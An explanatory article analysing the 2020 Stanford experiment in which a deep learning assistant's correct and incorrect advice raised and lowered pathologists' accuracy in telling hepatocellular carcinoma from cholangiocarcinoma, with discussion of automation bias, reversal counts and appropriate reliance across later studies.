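# Kiani et al. 2020: how wrong advice from a deep learning assistant lowered pathologists' accuracy on liver cancer

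## The Stanford experiment and its results

In February 2020, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues at Stanford University published *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, an experiment on how advice from a deep learning program changes the diagnoses of pathologists, the doctors who identify disease from tissue under a microscope. They asked 11 pathologists to distinguish between two types of liver cancer, with and without the program. The program did not significantly change their average accuracy, but correct advice raised accuracy and wrong advice lowered it sharply, even among specialists.

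By 2020, many papers had shown algorithms matching doctors on sets of stored images, but far fewer had measured how seeing an algorithm's answer affects a doctor's own diagnosis.

### The two cancers

Hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) arises from liver cells and is the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Cholangiocarcinoma (CC), the second most common, arises from the cells of the bile ducts. *Redefining Liver Transplantation Indications for Hepatic Malignancies* (Romeo, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HCC accounts for about 75–85% of primary liver cancers worldwide and CC for 10–15%.

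Distinguishing HCC from CC matters because their treatments differ, especially in the use of liver transplantation. Transplantation is an accepted treatment for HCC. It removes both the tumour and the diseased liver around it, and Romeo and colleagues describe it as the gold standard for early tumours that surgeons cannot cut out. When the Stanford team was writing, a diagnosis of CC often ruled out a transplant. Early transplants for CC inside the liver had poor results, with a historical five-year survival of 10–18%, according to Cillo, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) in *Present and future of liver transplantation for cholangiocellular carcinoma*.

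Doctors have since relaxed that rule slightly for selected patients. In the United States, HRSA's *Adult MELD Exceptions for Transplant Oncology* guides the reviewers who decide which patients get extra priority on the liver waiting list, and it now supports extra priority for some patients with CC inside the liver. The patient must have cirrhosis and a single tumour of at most 3 cm that surgeons cannot remove, and the tumour must have stayed stable for six months after treatment. So mistaking HCC for CC could still prevent a patient from getting a transplant, and the opposite mistake could send a scarce organ to someone whose cancer is likely to return.

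Pathologists usually begin with a slide stained with hematoxylin and eosin, the field's routine dyes, and their first impression determines which slower tests they order. Telling HCC from CC is fairly easy if the tumour cells still resemble the tissue they came from. If they don't, even pathologists who specialise in the gastrointestinal (GI) tract may be unable to tell. Kiani and colleagues had in mind a pathologist on call after hours who must give an opinion during surgery on a tumour outside their specialty, with no specialist to ask.

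### The assistant

The Stanford team built a web tool ("the assistant"). The pathologist looks through a digitised slide, crops one or more square patches of tumour, each half a millimetre across, and uploads them. Within seconds, the assistant returns probabilities for hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) and cholangiocarcinoma (CC), with heatmaps highlighting the areas of each patch most consistent with each diagnosis.

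The program behind the web page is a DenseNet, an image-recognition network in which every layer passes its output to all the later ones. The team trained it on 20,000 patches from 20 slides, ten of each cancer, in a public collection called the Cancer Genome Atlas. Each slide came from a different patient, so the training data covered only 20 tumours.

*Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues, November 2019), an earlier preprint version of the paper, explains how the team chose the final network. They started with a network already trained to classify ordinary images and trained 50 versions of it with randomly drawn settings. They kept the ten that did best on 24 further slides, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on another 26. It classified 23 of those 26 slides correctly (88.5%),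 which probably slightly overstates its accuracy, since the team had used the same slides to choose it. On the Stanford slides used in the experiment, which played no part in building the network, its accuracy was 84.2% (95% confidence interval 80.8–87.6%).

### How the experiment ran

The test set consisted of 80 slides, 40 of hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) and 40 of cholangiocarcinoma (CC). Each came from a different patient who had a tumour removed at Stanford between 2011 and 2017. A liver pathologist on the team reviewed each patient's full record, including special stains, scans and the original report, and agreed with every original diagnosis.

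The 11 readers all worked at Stanford, and the team sorted them by experience:

- Three GI specialists had diagnosed HCC and CC in daily practice for at least the past three years.
- Three specialists in other fields had 16 to 29 years of practice but had not diagnosed either cancer for at least five.
- Three trainees had seen a limited number of cases during their residency.
- Two pathologists fitted none of these groups, and the paper lists them as "not otherwise classified". Both were one year into independent practice in other specialties and had met HCC and CC during recent fellowship training.

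The team used a crossover design, in which each reader diagnosed the same 80 slides both with and without the assistant. In the first session, readers used the assistant for half of the slides. At least two weeks later, to let memories of the slides fade, they diagnosed all 80 again with the conditions swapped. The team randomly chose which readers started with the assistant. This produced 880 pairs of assisted and unassisted diagnoses, each pair by one pathologist on one slide, so good and bad readers and easy and hard slides were equally represented in both conditions.

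On assisted slides the readers had to upload at least one patch and look at the output before they recorded a diagnosis. They couldn't skip the assistant when a slide looked easy, as they might at work. They recorded only one diagnosis per assisted slide, after seeing the output, so there is no record of what they thought just before it appeared. In both conditions they had only the routinely stained slide, with no clinical history, scans or special stains.

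The main result depends on whether the assistant was right about a slide, which Kiani and colleagues scored separately for each reader. Readers chose their own patches from a slide, so each got their own set of probabilities. Kiani and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the patches a reader had uploaded from a slide, and took whichever cancer came out above 50% as the assistant's answer. The same slide could therefore count as a correct call for one reader and a wrong one for another.

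The pathologists saw the probabilities for each patch rather than that averaged prediction. A prediction counted as wrong may have given the wrong cancer a probability of 52% or 99%, and the headline figures combine both cases.

### Average accuracy

Unassisted, the 11 readers diagnosed 89.8% of slides correctly. With the assistant they reached 91.4%.

| Readers | Correct, unassisted | Correct, assisted |
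|---|---|---|
| GI specialists (3) | 227 of 240 (94.6%) | 231 of 240 (96.3%) |
| Other specialists (3) | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 209 of 240 (87.1%) |
| Trainees (3) | 206 of 240 (85.8%) | 215 of 240 (89.6%) |
| Not otherwise classified (2) | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 149 of 160 (93.1%) |
| All 11 | 790 of 880 (89.8%) | 804 of 880 (91.4%) |

To test the difference, Kiani and colleagues fitted a regression model that accounted for the reader's experience, the tumour's grade, and the remaining differences between individual readers and slides. The model gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct diagnosis with assistance divided by the odds without it. A value above 1 means that assistance helped, and one below 1 means that it hurt. For all 11 readers the odds ratio was 1.281, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.882 to 1.862 and a p-value of 0.184. The interval ranges from a small loss to a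 substantial gain, so the experiment established neither that the assistant improves accuracy on average nor that it makes no difference.

### When the assistant was right, and when it was wrong

The average combines two large, opposite effects. Kiani and colleagues fitted the same model separately to the slides on which the assistant gave a reader the right answer and those on which it gave the wrong one. The odds ratio was 4.289 (95% confidence interval 2.360 to 7.794) when the assistant was right and 0.253 (0.126 to 0.507) when it was wrong.

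A pathologist who gets 90% of slides right has odds of 9 to 1 of being correct. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 4.289 would raise accuracy to about 97%, while multiplying them by the odds ratio of 0.253 would lower it to about 69%.

The paper reports this part of the result in percentages and odds ratios, but its percentages and sample sizes are enough to recover the counts. The assistant was right on 741 of the 880 assisted readings, and the pathologists were right on 725 of those (97.8%). It was wrong on the other 139, and the pathologists were right on only 79 of those (56.8%), close to the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

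The odds ratio gives a rough estimate of how well the same readers did on the same 139 slides without the assistant. With assistance, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 79 to 60. Dividing by 0.253 gives unassisted odds of about 5 to 1, or a little over 80% correct. This is only a guide, because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for reader and slide, but it suggests that wrong advice led the group to miss about one correct diagnosis for every four of those readings.

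Average accuracy barely changed because the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice nearly cancelled. The assistant was right about five times as often as it was wrong, but the pathologists already diagnosed most of the slides it got right without help, which left little room for improvement. Wrong advice affected fewer readings but lowered accuracy much more on them. In total, correct diagnoses rose by 14, from 790 to 804.

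Kiani and colleagues report that both effects held at every level of experience and difficulty. They describe a risk of "anchoring" in the preprint and "automation bias" in the published paper, terms that imply a particular explanation for what the readers did.

### Harder tumours

Pathologists grade a tumour by how much its cells differ from the tissue they came from. Grade 1 cells resemble that tissue closely, and grade 3 cells hardly do. The team used grade as a proxy for difficulty. The counts below again come from the published percentages, this time also using their confidence intervals.

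| Tumour grade | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | All assisted readings | All unassisted readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 654 of 666 (98.2%) | 68 of 104 (65.4%) | 722 of 770 (93.8%) | 706 of 770 (91.7%) |
| 3 | 71 of 75 (94.7%) | 11 of 35 (31.4%) | 82 of 110 (74.5%) | 84 of 110 (76.4%) |

On grade 3 tumours, readers who got wrong advice were right 31% of the time. The task had only two possible answers, so all 24 of their mistakes matched the assistant's answer. Kiani and colleagues compare the 31% with the readers' unassisted accuracy on all grade 3 slides, which was 76%, and suggest that pathologists may have leaned on the assistant more when the slide was difficult. That is plausible, but the slides the assistant got wrong may well have been harder for people too. If so, the readers would have scored below 76% on them even without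 advice, which would explain part of the gap.

The assistant was least reliable where the readers most needed help, a point the paper doesn't dwell on. It was right on 86% of readings of grade 1 and 2 tumours but only 68% of readings of grade 3 tumours. On the grade 3 slides overall, the readers did no better with it than without it (82 correct against 84), so the whole net gain in the experiment came from the easier tumours. However, the grade 3 figures rest on only 110 readings, from 11 people looking at ten slides, and a different ten might have given noticeably different results.

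### The gain for nine of the 11 readers

In the published paper, Kiani and colleagues also analyzed the results without the two pathologists "not otherwise classified". Assistance significantly improved the accuracy of the other nine, from 635 correct readings out of 720 to 655. The odds ratio was 1.499 (p = 0.045), and its confidence interval, 1.007 to 2.230, only just excludes 1.

Kiani et al. excluded the two pathologists because the other nine had well-defined levels of experience. This reason has some merit, since two people with mixed backgrounds don't make much of a group, and the preprint already put them in a separate category. But the paper describes their experience about as precisely as anyone else's, and the regression model already allows for differences between the groups. The two were also the most accurate group without the assistant, ahead even of the GI specialists. Excluding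 them removes the only group that did worse with the assistant, falling from 155 correct readings of 160 to 149.

The team calls the nine-reader analysis a sensitivity analysis, which normally tests whether a main finding survives a change of method. Here the main finding was no significant improvement, and the change of method produced a significant one. The paper does not say that the team had planned the exclusion before seeing the results. The main text of the preprint, published three months earlier, contains no nine-reader analysis. It gives almost the same figures for all 11 readers (an odds ratio of 1.287 and the same p-value of 0.184), and Uyumazturk and colleagues conclude from them that overall accuracy did not improve. The 11-reader result deserves more trust, because the nine-reader p-value is close to the threshold and excluding two readers changed the finding.

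The choice of readers affects how the paper describes its findings. In the discussion, Kiani and colleagues treat the improvement with assistance as surprising because the assistant alone (84%) was less accurate than the pathologists alone (88%). The 88% matches the result for the nine readers, whereas all 11 together scored 90%. Kiani and colleagues also argue that pathologist and assistant complement each other, since the pair did better than either alone. The results for all 11 readers follow that order (91.4% for the pair, 89.8% for pathologists alone and 84.2% for the assistant alone), but the difference between 91.4% and 89.8% was not statistically significant.

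Kiani et al. offer several reasons why the assistant may have scored low on its own. It saw only a few patches, while the pathologist saw the whole slide. The 50% cut-off used to score it was also crude. And because pathologists had to upload patches even when the diagnosis seemed obvious to them, they may have cropped carelessly and given the assistant poor images from easy slides. But careless cropping can't explain all of the assistant's errors on the easier tumours. The pathologists got 36 of those 104 readings wrong, so the diagnosis can hardly have been obvious in all of them.

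Later reviews emphasize different results from the paper. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 scoping review, includes the assistant and describes performance as improving for everyone except the two unclassified pathologists. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, focuses on the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice, and ranks the experiment among the clearest evidence from liver pathology that the same tool can improve some diagnoses and worsen others.

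### Limitations

Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was far from ordinary practice. A pathologist at work would have the patient's history, scans, earlier reports and blood tests, such as a raised alpha-fetoprotein level, which points toward HCC, and could order special stains for doubtful cases. Any of these might expose a wrong answer from the assistant, so the harm measured here could be larger than in a clinic where pathologists have time to use them. This is less reassuring for the after-hours consultations that motivated the project, because pathologists there have to give a preliminary opinion quickly.

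The team also notes that the study used few slides (70 to build and check the network, 80 to test it) and that it needs more readers from more hospitals. Because readers picked the patches by hand, the quality of the advice varied between readers. The team suggests that a program that reads the whole slide, or picks its own patches, might have a more consistent effect.

The researchers left out the rare tumours that combine HCC and CC. *Insights into artificial intelligence-based digital pathology in hepatobiliary and pancreatic cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that models trained on several collections of slides now separate HCC from CC accurately, but that combined tumours are still a challenge.

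The even split between the two cancers was also deliberate, and it did not reflect the Stanford archive from which the team drew its slides, where patients with HCC outnumbered patients with CC by 250 to 74. A pathologist there would have good reason to expect HCC before looking at the slide, and to be warier of an assistant that answered CC, but that expectation was no help in a test set with 40 of each.

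## Whether the result shows automation bias

The Stanford experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice caused wrong diagnoses. Kiani and colleagues raise automation bias as a possible reason, meaning that the pathologists let the assistant's answer replace their own examination of the slide. The experiment didn't record enough about how the pathologists reached their diagnoses to test this explanation.

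### What the term means

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in aviation research. They defined it as using an automated cue instead of carefully looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Kiani and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*.

Later definitions vary a little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2010 account by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which users treat automated suggestions as infallible and trust them blindly instead of staying vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. All of these definitions describe a failure to look for or weigh other information, and a wrong final answer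 is only indirect evidence of that failure.

Researchers distinguish commission errors, which people make by acting on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, which they make because the system gave no warning. If a program marks suspicious spots in a lymph node, a pathologist who overlooks an unmarked tumour makes an omission error, while one who reports cancer in a harmless marked spot makes a commission error. The Stanford assistant always gave advice, returning probabilities for both cancers on every patch, so the pathologists using it could make only commission errors.

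Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who reviewed the medical research in 2012, proposed measuring automation bias by counting harmful reversals, in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. To count these reversals, researchers need to know what the clinician thought without the advice.

### The output changed diagnoses

There can be automation bias only if the assistant's output affected the diagnoses. The crossover design gives strong evidence that it did. On slides that the assistant got wrong, its help cut the same readers' odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without it.

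On the slides the assistant got wrong, the readers did much better unassisted than assisted. Some slides are hard for both programs and people, which could explain why the readers did badly on these slides, but not this difference, since the same readers judged the same slides both ways.

The experiment may also exaggerate the harm of wrong advice, because whether the assistant was wrong depended on which patches the reader cropped during the assisted session. Suppose a reader concentrated on an unrepresentative corner of an HCC that looked like CC. The reader might have called it CC even without the advice, and the assistant, given patches from that corner, would have agreed. Weeks later, without the assistant, the same reader might have looked elsewhere on the slide and got it right. The wrong advice would then appear to have caused the error, although the corner had misled both of them.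 The same kind of coincidence would exaggerate the benefit of correct advice.

The team's regression adjusts for the slide and the reader, but not for where on the slide the reader looked that day. Differences in where readers looked probably explain only part of an effect this large. The team published the uploaded patches and the data behind its statistics, so others could check this, for instance by analyzing only the slides that the assistant got wrong for nearly every reader.

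### The changes ran towards the assistant's answer

All 60 mistakes that pathologists made on slides the assistant got wrong matched its answer. But there were only two possible diagnoses, so any mistake on these slides had to match, whether the pathologist trusted the assistant, was distracted by it, or guessed at random.

Pathologists did better when the assistant's advice was correct, as one would expect if they moved towards whatever it displayed. Distraction is an unlikely explanation because it would have lowered their accuracy on those slides too.

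### Nobody recorded how the readers used the slide

We can't tell from the Stanford data whether readers who followed wrong advice copied it or weighed it against their own view of the slide. Two readers could each record CC for a tumour that is really HCC. One glances at the slide, crops a patch and copies the assistant's answer. The other studies the slide, leans slightly towards HCC, sees that the assistant gives CC a probability of 90%, and decides after some thought that the assistant is more likely to be right. Only the first reader shows automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense. Whether the second gave the advice too much weight depends on how accurate the assistant was.

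Some features of the procedure made blind copying harder. Readers had to find the tumour and choose a patch before they could get any output, so they couldn't skip the slide. An administrator also sat in on every session, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. But Kiani and colleagues don't report how long readers spent on each slide or how much of it they viewed. Either figure would have helped show whether readers examined assisted slides less thoroughly.

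Recording each pathologist's diagnosis just before the assistant's output appeared would also have helped. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study whose participants included students, compared answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. This design records changes of mind directly, although committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it. It also doesn't show whether someone changed their mind carelessly or after careful thought.

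### Anchoring and heatmaps

Uyumazturk and colleagues used the word "anchoring" in the preprint. The term comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work and means giving too much weight to an initial piece of information, even an irrelevant one. In this strict sense it fits the experiment poorly, because the readers saw the slide before the assistant's output. If anything anchored them, it was their own first impression, which should have protected them against wrong advice.

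Rosbach and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a systematic shift from a person's own estimate towards a machine's, and treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias. A common measure of such shifts is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first estimates 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Nobody can calculate this weight for the Stanford readers, because they gave no initial diagnosis and chose between two categories.

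The heatmaps may also have persuaded some readers. According to the preprint, the team scaled them by probability, so when the assistant was confident but wrong, the misleading areas were highlighted more brightly. A reader who studied the highlighted cells and found them convincing was weighing evidence, however misleading, rather than simply deferring to the assistant. Every assisted reading included both probabilities and heatmaps, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

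### Reversals in tumour cell estimates

Rosbach and colleagues came closer to Goddard's measure. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests fail when a sample contains too little tumour. Participants judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

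An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the program. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Harmful switches therefore made up about 7% of assisted estimates, within the 6–11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other medical fields. They outnumbered helpful switches even though the program brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

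The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where a harmful reversal was impossible because the program was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the participant was right at first and then saw wrong advice. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the Stanford readers' 43% error rate, which covers only slides that the assistant got wrong.

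Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) argue in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that counting reversals isolates automation bias from other cognitive biases. The count excludes people who were wrong all along, but it doesn't exclude ordinary inconsistency. Someone might estimate 22% one week and 27% a few weeks later even without advice. If the true figure was 20% and the program had estimated 35%, the experiment would count this change as a harmful reversal. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

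The same gap affects the evidence for anchoring. In a regression predicting participants' final estimates, the coefficient was 0.55 for their own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the program's. The 0.44 probably overstates the program's influence. A participant who ignored the program and made a fresh estimate would still tend to get a similar number, because both estimates would be based on the same cells.

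Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and that automation bias did not appear to be the main bias.

### Agreeing with wrong advice

Counting agreement alone can be misleading, as a larger trial shows. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the program PulmoFoundation with eight pathologists. Each diagnosed 658 cases with and without it, four weeks apart and in random order, for a total of 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 91.7% with the program and 83.2% without it.

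The program displayed a wrong answer in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without the program, so most of the agreement came from cases that were hard for both the pathologist and the program. The other 12 were harmful reversals, in which the pathologist was right without the program but wrong with it.

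Twelve out of 120 understates the effect, because the pathologists could have been right without the program on at most 39 of these readings: the 12 reversals and the 27 in which they did not end up agreeing with the wrong answer. So when the program was wrong about a case that a pathologist could diagnose correctly alone, the pathologist ended up with its wrong answer at least 31% of the time.

The trial also shows some ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists were right without the program and wrong with it in 32 readings, including the 12 reversals. In at least 19 of the other 20, the program had displayed the correct answer, so wrong advice can't have caused the error. Some pathologists also did their assisted readings first. For them, a "reversal" means that they got a case wrong with the program and right a month later without it, and nobody observed them change their minds.

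Counting reversals can also miss harm. The 81 could include readings in which a pathologist misjudged a case alone and would have caught the mistake on a second look if the program had not given the same wrong answer.

The distinction also matters for a smaller French trial, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), in which eight pathologists graded 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without an AI program. In 19 assisted readings, both the program and the pathologist missed an invasive cancer. The paper calls these "induced errors", but the pathologists had recognised the cancer unassisted in only five of them. The program may have contributed to some of the other 14, but the comparison gives no evidence that it did. Overall, the pathologists detected 88.8% of the cancers with the program and 82.7% without it.

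| Experiment | Assisted readings | Reader and program both wrong | Of these, reader right when unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiani and colleagues | 880 | 60 | Not published |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,264 | 93 with the same wrong answer | 12 |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 312 (invasive cancers only) | 19 | 5 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | Not published | 38 |

Kiani and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 errors that agreed with the wrong advice were reversals. The odds ratio implies that the advice caused roughly 35 to 40 of them. If that rough estimate is right, the share is more than half, much larger than in the lung or larynx trials. Shared difficulty therefore explains less of the Stanford result, although the coincidence of patches may have inflated the estimate.

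### How later papers cite the result

Kiani and colleagues cautiously wrote that the finding "raises concerns" about effects such as automation bias. Some later papers are less careful. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. It describes the assistant as improving overall performance but leading readers to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases.

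Both parts of that description are inaccurate. The improvement across all 11 readers was not statistically significant, and wrong advice also lowered accuracy on the easier tumours. A reader who trusts the review might conclude that wrong advice does no harm in straightforward cases. Elnaeem does warn that the evidence comes from outside ultrasound and may not apply to it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* is more accurate because it reports that the overall gain was not significant and doesn't attribute the harm from wrong advice to a particular bias.

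Rosbach and colleagues don't cite the Stanford experiment in either paper, and describe their own as the first systematic study of automation bias and anchoring in pathology. The claim is defensible, since Kiani and colleagues set out to test an assistant and only raised automation bias when discussing the results. Still, the Stanford team had measured the effect of wrong AI advice on pathologists' diagnoses six years earlier. Their experiment also had one advantage over the later one. Half of the readings with the assistant came before the unassisted ones, so practice with the slides is a less likely explanation for the difference.

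## How much weight the advice deserved

Even a sensible pathologist would sometimes make a mistake by following the assistant. Advice that is usually right helps a pathologist who is unsure, but no one can follow it only when it is correct. So the Stanford pathologists' lower accuracy when the advice was wrong doesn't by itself show that they trusted the assistant too much. Whether they did depends on how much the same advice would have swayed a good pathologist.

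Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Researchers define over-reliance less consistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the term for any acceptance of incorrect advice, whether the cause was poor judgement or bad luck. A stricter definition covers only poor judgement, where people give advice more weight than is justified by its accuracy and its overlap with what they already know.

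### A single slide

Suppose a reader studies a slide and is 80% sure that the tumour is HCC, which is odds of 4 to 1. The assistant, which is right 84.2% of the time, answers CC. Bayes' rule gives the new odds. The reader multiplies the old odds by the chance that the assistant would answer CC if the tumour were HCC (15.8%), divided by the chance that it would answer CC if the tumour were CC (84.2%):

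4 × 0.158 / 0.842 ≈ 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of about 43% that the tumour is HCC. CC is now the more likely diagnosis, so the reader should switch, even though in about 43 of every 100 such cases the switch will replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

A pathologist who starts out 90% sure of HCC should still be 63% sure after the assistant disagrees, and so should keep the diagnosis. In general, a pathologist should switch only if their initial confidence is lower than the assistant's accuracy, which is 84.2% here.

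The calculation assumes that the assistant is equally accurate on both cancers, that its errors are independent of the reader's, and that a reader who feels 80% sure is right 80% of the time. It also treats the advice as a diagnosis with no probability attached, whereas the Stanford readers saw probabilities. If those probabilities were accurate, the same reader's confidence should have fallen from 80% to 79% on seeing CC at 52%, but to 4% on seeing CC at 99%.

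Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, repeat a simpler rule from earlier work on automation. People who can't tell an AI's errors from its correct answers should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. By that rule, the Stanford readers should have ignored the assistant. But the rule doesn't account for readers being surer of some slides than of others. A less accurate assistant can still help with the slides they are unsure about.

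### All the slides together

A simple signal-detection model extends the calculation to the whole experiment. In this model, each slide gives the reader some amount of evidence, which follows one bell curve for HCC slides and another for CC slides. The curves have equal variances but different centres, and the reader picks the diagnosis whose centre is nearer to the evidence.

A reader who is right 89.8% of the time, as the Stanford readers were without help, must have curves centred 1.27 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. The advice of an independent assistant with 84.2% accuracy is then worth as much as 0.66 standard deviations of the reader's own evidence. (The advice changes the logarithm of the odds by ln(0.842/0.158) = 1.67, and each standard deviation of evidence changes it by 2 × 1.27 = 2.54.) An ideal reader adds this amount when the assistant is right and loses it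 when the assistant is wrong. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

- accuracy when the assistant is right = Φ(1.27 + 0.66) ≈ 97%
- accuracy when the assistant is wrong = Φ(1.27 − 0.66) ≈ 73%
- overall accuracy = 0.842 × 97.3% + 0.158 × 73.0% ≈ 93.5%

Even a reader who used the advice perfectly would fall from 90% to 73% accuracy on the slides the assistant got wrong. The Stanford readers were as accurate as this ideal reader when the assistant was right (97.8%) but much less accurate when it was wrong (56.8%). Their overall accuracy was 91.4%.

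The missing 16 points could come from over-reliance or from slides that are hard for both people and programs. The model excludes the second explanation by assuming independent errors. Kiani and colleagues don't report the readers' unassisted accuracy on the slides the assistant got wrong, but their odds ratios allow two estimates of it. The odds ratio for wrong advice gives a little over 80%. The odds ratio for correct advice, combined with the total of correct unassisted readings, gives 81%. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, because odds ratios from a regression like this one are usually further from 1 than those from pooled counts. A range of roughly 75 to 81% seems reasonable, well below the readers' 89.8% on all slides.

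The model can include this overlap. Suppose the readers alone were right on 80% of the slides that the assistant got wrong, and therefore on about 92% of the others. An ideal reader who knew this would give the advice less weight, roughly 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.66, because the assistant is wrong more often on the slides that leave the reader unsure. A reader who knew the assistant's average accuracy but overlooked the shared difficulty would still give the advice a weight of 0.66.

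| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone (estimated) | 92% | 80% | 89.8% |
| Ideal reader, independent errors | 97% | 73% | 93.5% |
| Ideal reader, shared difficulty | 97% | 64% | 91.7% |
| Reader who overlooks the shared difficulty | 98% | 57% | 91.5% |
| Stanford readers with the assistant | 97.8% | 56.8% | 91.4% |

The last two rows are almost identical. On these assumptions, the Stanford readers gave the assistant about as much weight as its average accuracy deserved, and their only mistake was treating its answer as fully independent of their own. Of the 23 points they lost on wrong advice, about 16 were an unavoidable result of listening to an imperfect adviser, and about seven came from over-reliance. The over-reliance barely affected overall accuracy, because extra corrections on other slides roughly offset the extra errors.

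This is an illustration, and the close match is partly luck. The reader in the fourth row would score 51% on wrong advice if the readers' unassisted accuracy on those slides was 75%, and 59% if it was 81%. The model also treats 11 people of very different skill as one reader and leaves out the probabilities and heatmaps, which might have let an ideal reader do better. Unrepresentative patches could also explain part of the loss. Still, given this calculation, it is hard to read the 56.8% as a sign of blind trust.

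### What the readers knew about the assistant

Both calculations give the reader the assistant's accuracy, which the Stanford pathologists seem not to have known. Kiani and colleagues describe a short tutorial document and four practice slides, two of each cancer, but mention no briefing on the assistant's accuracy. On the practice slides, the pathologists learned the true diagnosis before they uploaded patches and looked at the output.

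Four slides give little evidence of how accurate the assistant is. An assistant that is right 84.2% of the time gets all four right about half the time, and one that is right 95% of the time does so about 81% of the time. A reader who saw four correct answers might have concluded that the assistant was nearly infallible. Someone who believed it was 95% accurate would sensibly drop a diagnosis of HCC held with 90% confidence if the assistant disagreed, although its true accuracy would justify keeping the diagnosis. This over-reliance comes from a wrong belief about the assistant rather than from a failure to examine the slide.

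The readers also couldn't have known that the assistant's accuracy fell to 68% on grade 3 tumours. At that accuracy, the reader who was 80% sure of HCC should have lowered their confidence only to 65% and kept the diagnosis. A pathologist can see that a tumour is poorly differentiated, so a warning that the assistant was less accurate on such tumours would have been easy to apply.

At work, people can learn from experience how much weight a program's advice deserves. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing a program to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the program was reliable, or they may have been checking its findings less carefully.

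### Counting corrected errors and kept answers

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that start from a person's answer before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that they correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of their initial correct answers that they keep after wrong advice. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice in those cases.

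The Stanford study can't provide either figure, because the pathologists didn't record a diagnosis of assisted slides before seeing the advice. Their unassisted diagnosis from the other session is only a rough substitute.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. When participants saw only the verdict, they corrected 30% of their errors after right advice and kept 72% of their correct answers after wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%. The explanations helped people accept right advice, although this result was borderline (p = 0.05), and did not measurably weaken their resistance to wrong advice.

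Perfect reliance would score 100% on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues concede that this is only a theoretical goal, since people can't detect random errors. In the signal-detection model with independent errors, even the ideal reader with an 84.2%-accurate assistant corrects only about 74% of errors and keeps about 81% of correct answers. A low score on either measure therefore doesn't prove poor judgement unless we know the best possible score.

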